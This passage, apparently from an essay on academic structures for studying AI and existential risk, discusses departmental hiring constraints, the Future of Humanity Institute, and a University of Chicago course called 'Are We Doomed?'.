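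A professor with a permanent post in a department can study long-term AI risk for decades, supervise students and help decide whom to hire. But the department fills posts by subfield, and it may wait years for a vacancy. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was inside a philosophy faculty, found it almost impossible to appoint senior people whose main discipline was something else. A political scientist who wanted to bring a computer scientist into the department would probably have the same difficulty.

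Centres and departments could complement each other if people moved between them. A centre could develop a new question quickly, and departments could then test the answers over a longer period. Sandberg says FHI meant to work this way, developing a neglected subject until others were ready to take it over. Computer scientists did take over AI safety, but most of the people who took over the political questions were in think tanks and companies.

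### A course at Chicago

Researchers can start with fewer resources by teaching. At the University of Chicago, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist and computational scientist James Evans taught a course called "Are We Doomed?" online in 2021 and in person in early 2024. Rivka Galchen, who attended for the *New Yorker*, describes several dozen undergraduate and graduate students meeting for three hours every Thursday. Each week a guest expert spoke on a subject such as nuclear war, climate change or AI. Students read scientific reports and chapters of Ord's *The Precipice*, and watched *Dr. Strangelove* and *Wall-E*.

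Holz thought of the course after a run of discoveries about black holes left him wanting to do something that felt relevant. He also founded the university's Existential Risk Laboratory. An astrophysicist with his record has little to lose by teaching a course on the end of the world, because his department is unlikely to judge him by it. Drezner's course at Tufts shows that a political scientist can teach the subject too.

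A course like this introduces students to the arguments before they specialise, and it doesn't require any department to claim the subject as its own. But a student who left Holz and Evans's classroom wanting to write a dissertation on AI and war would still have to find a political scientist willing to supervise it.
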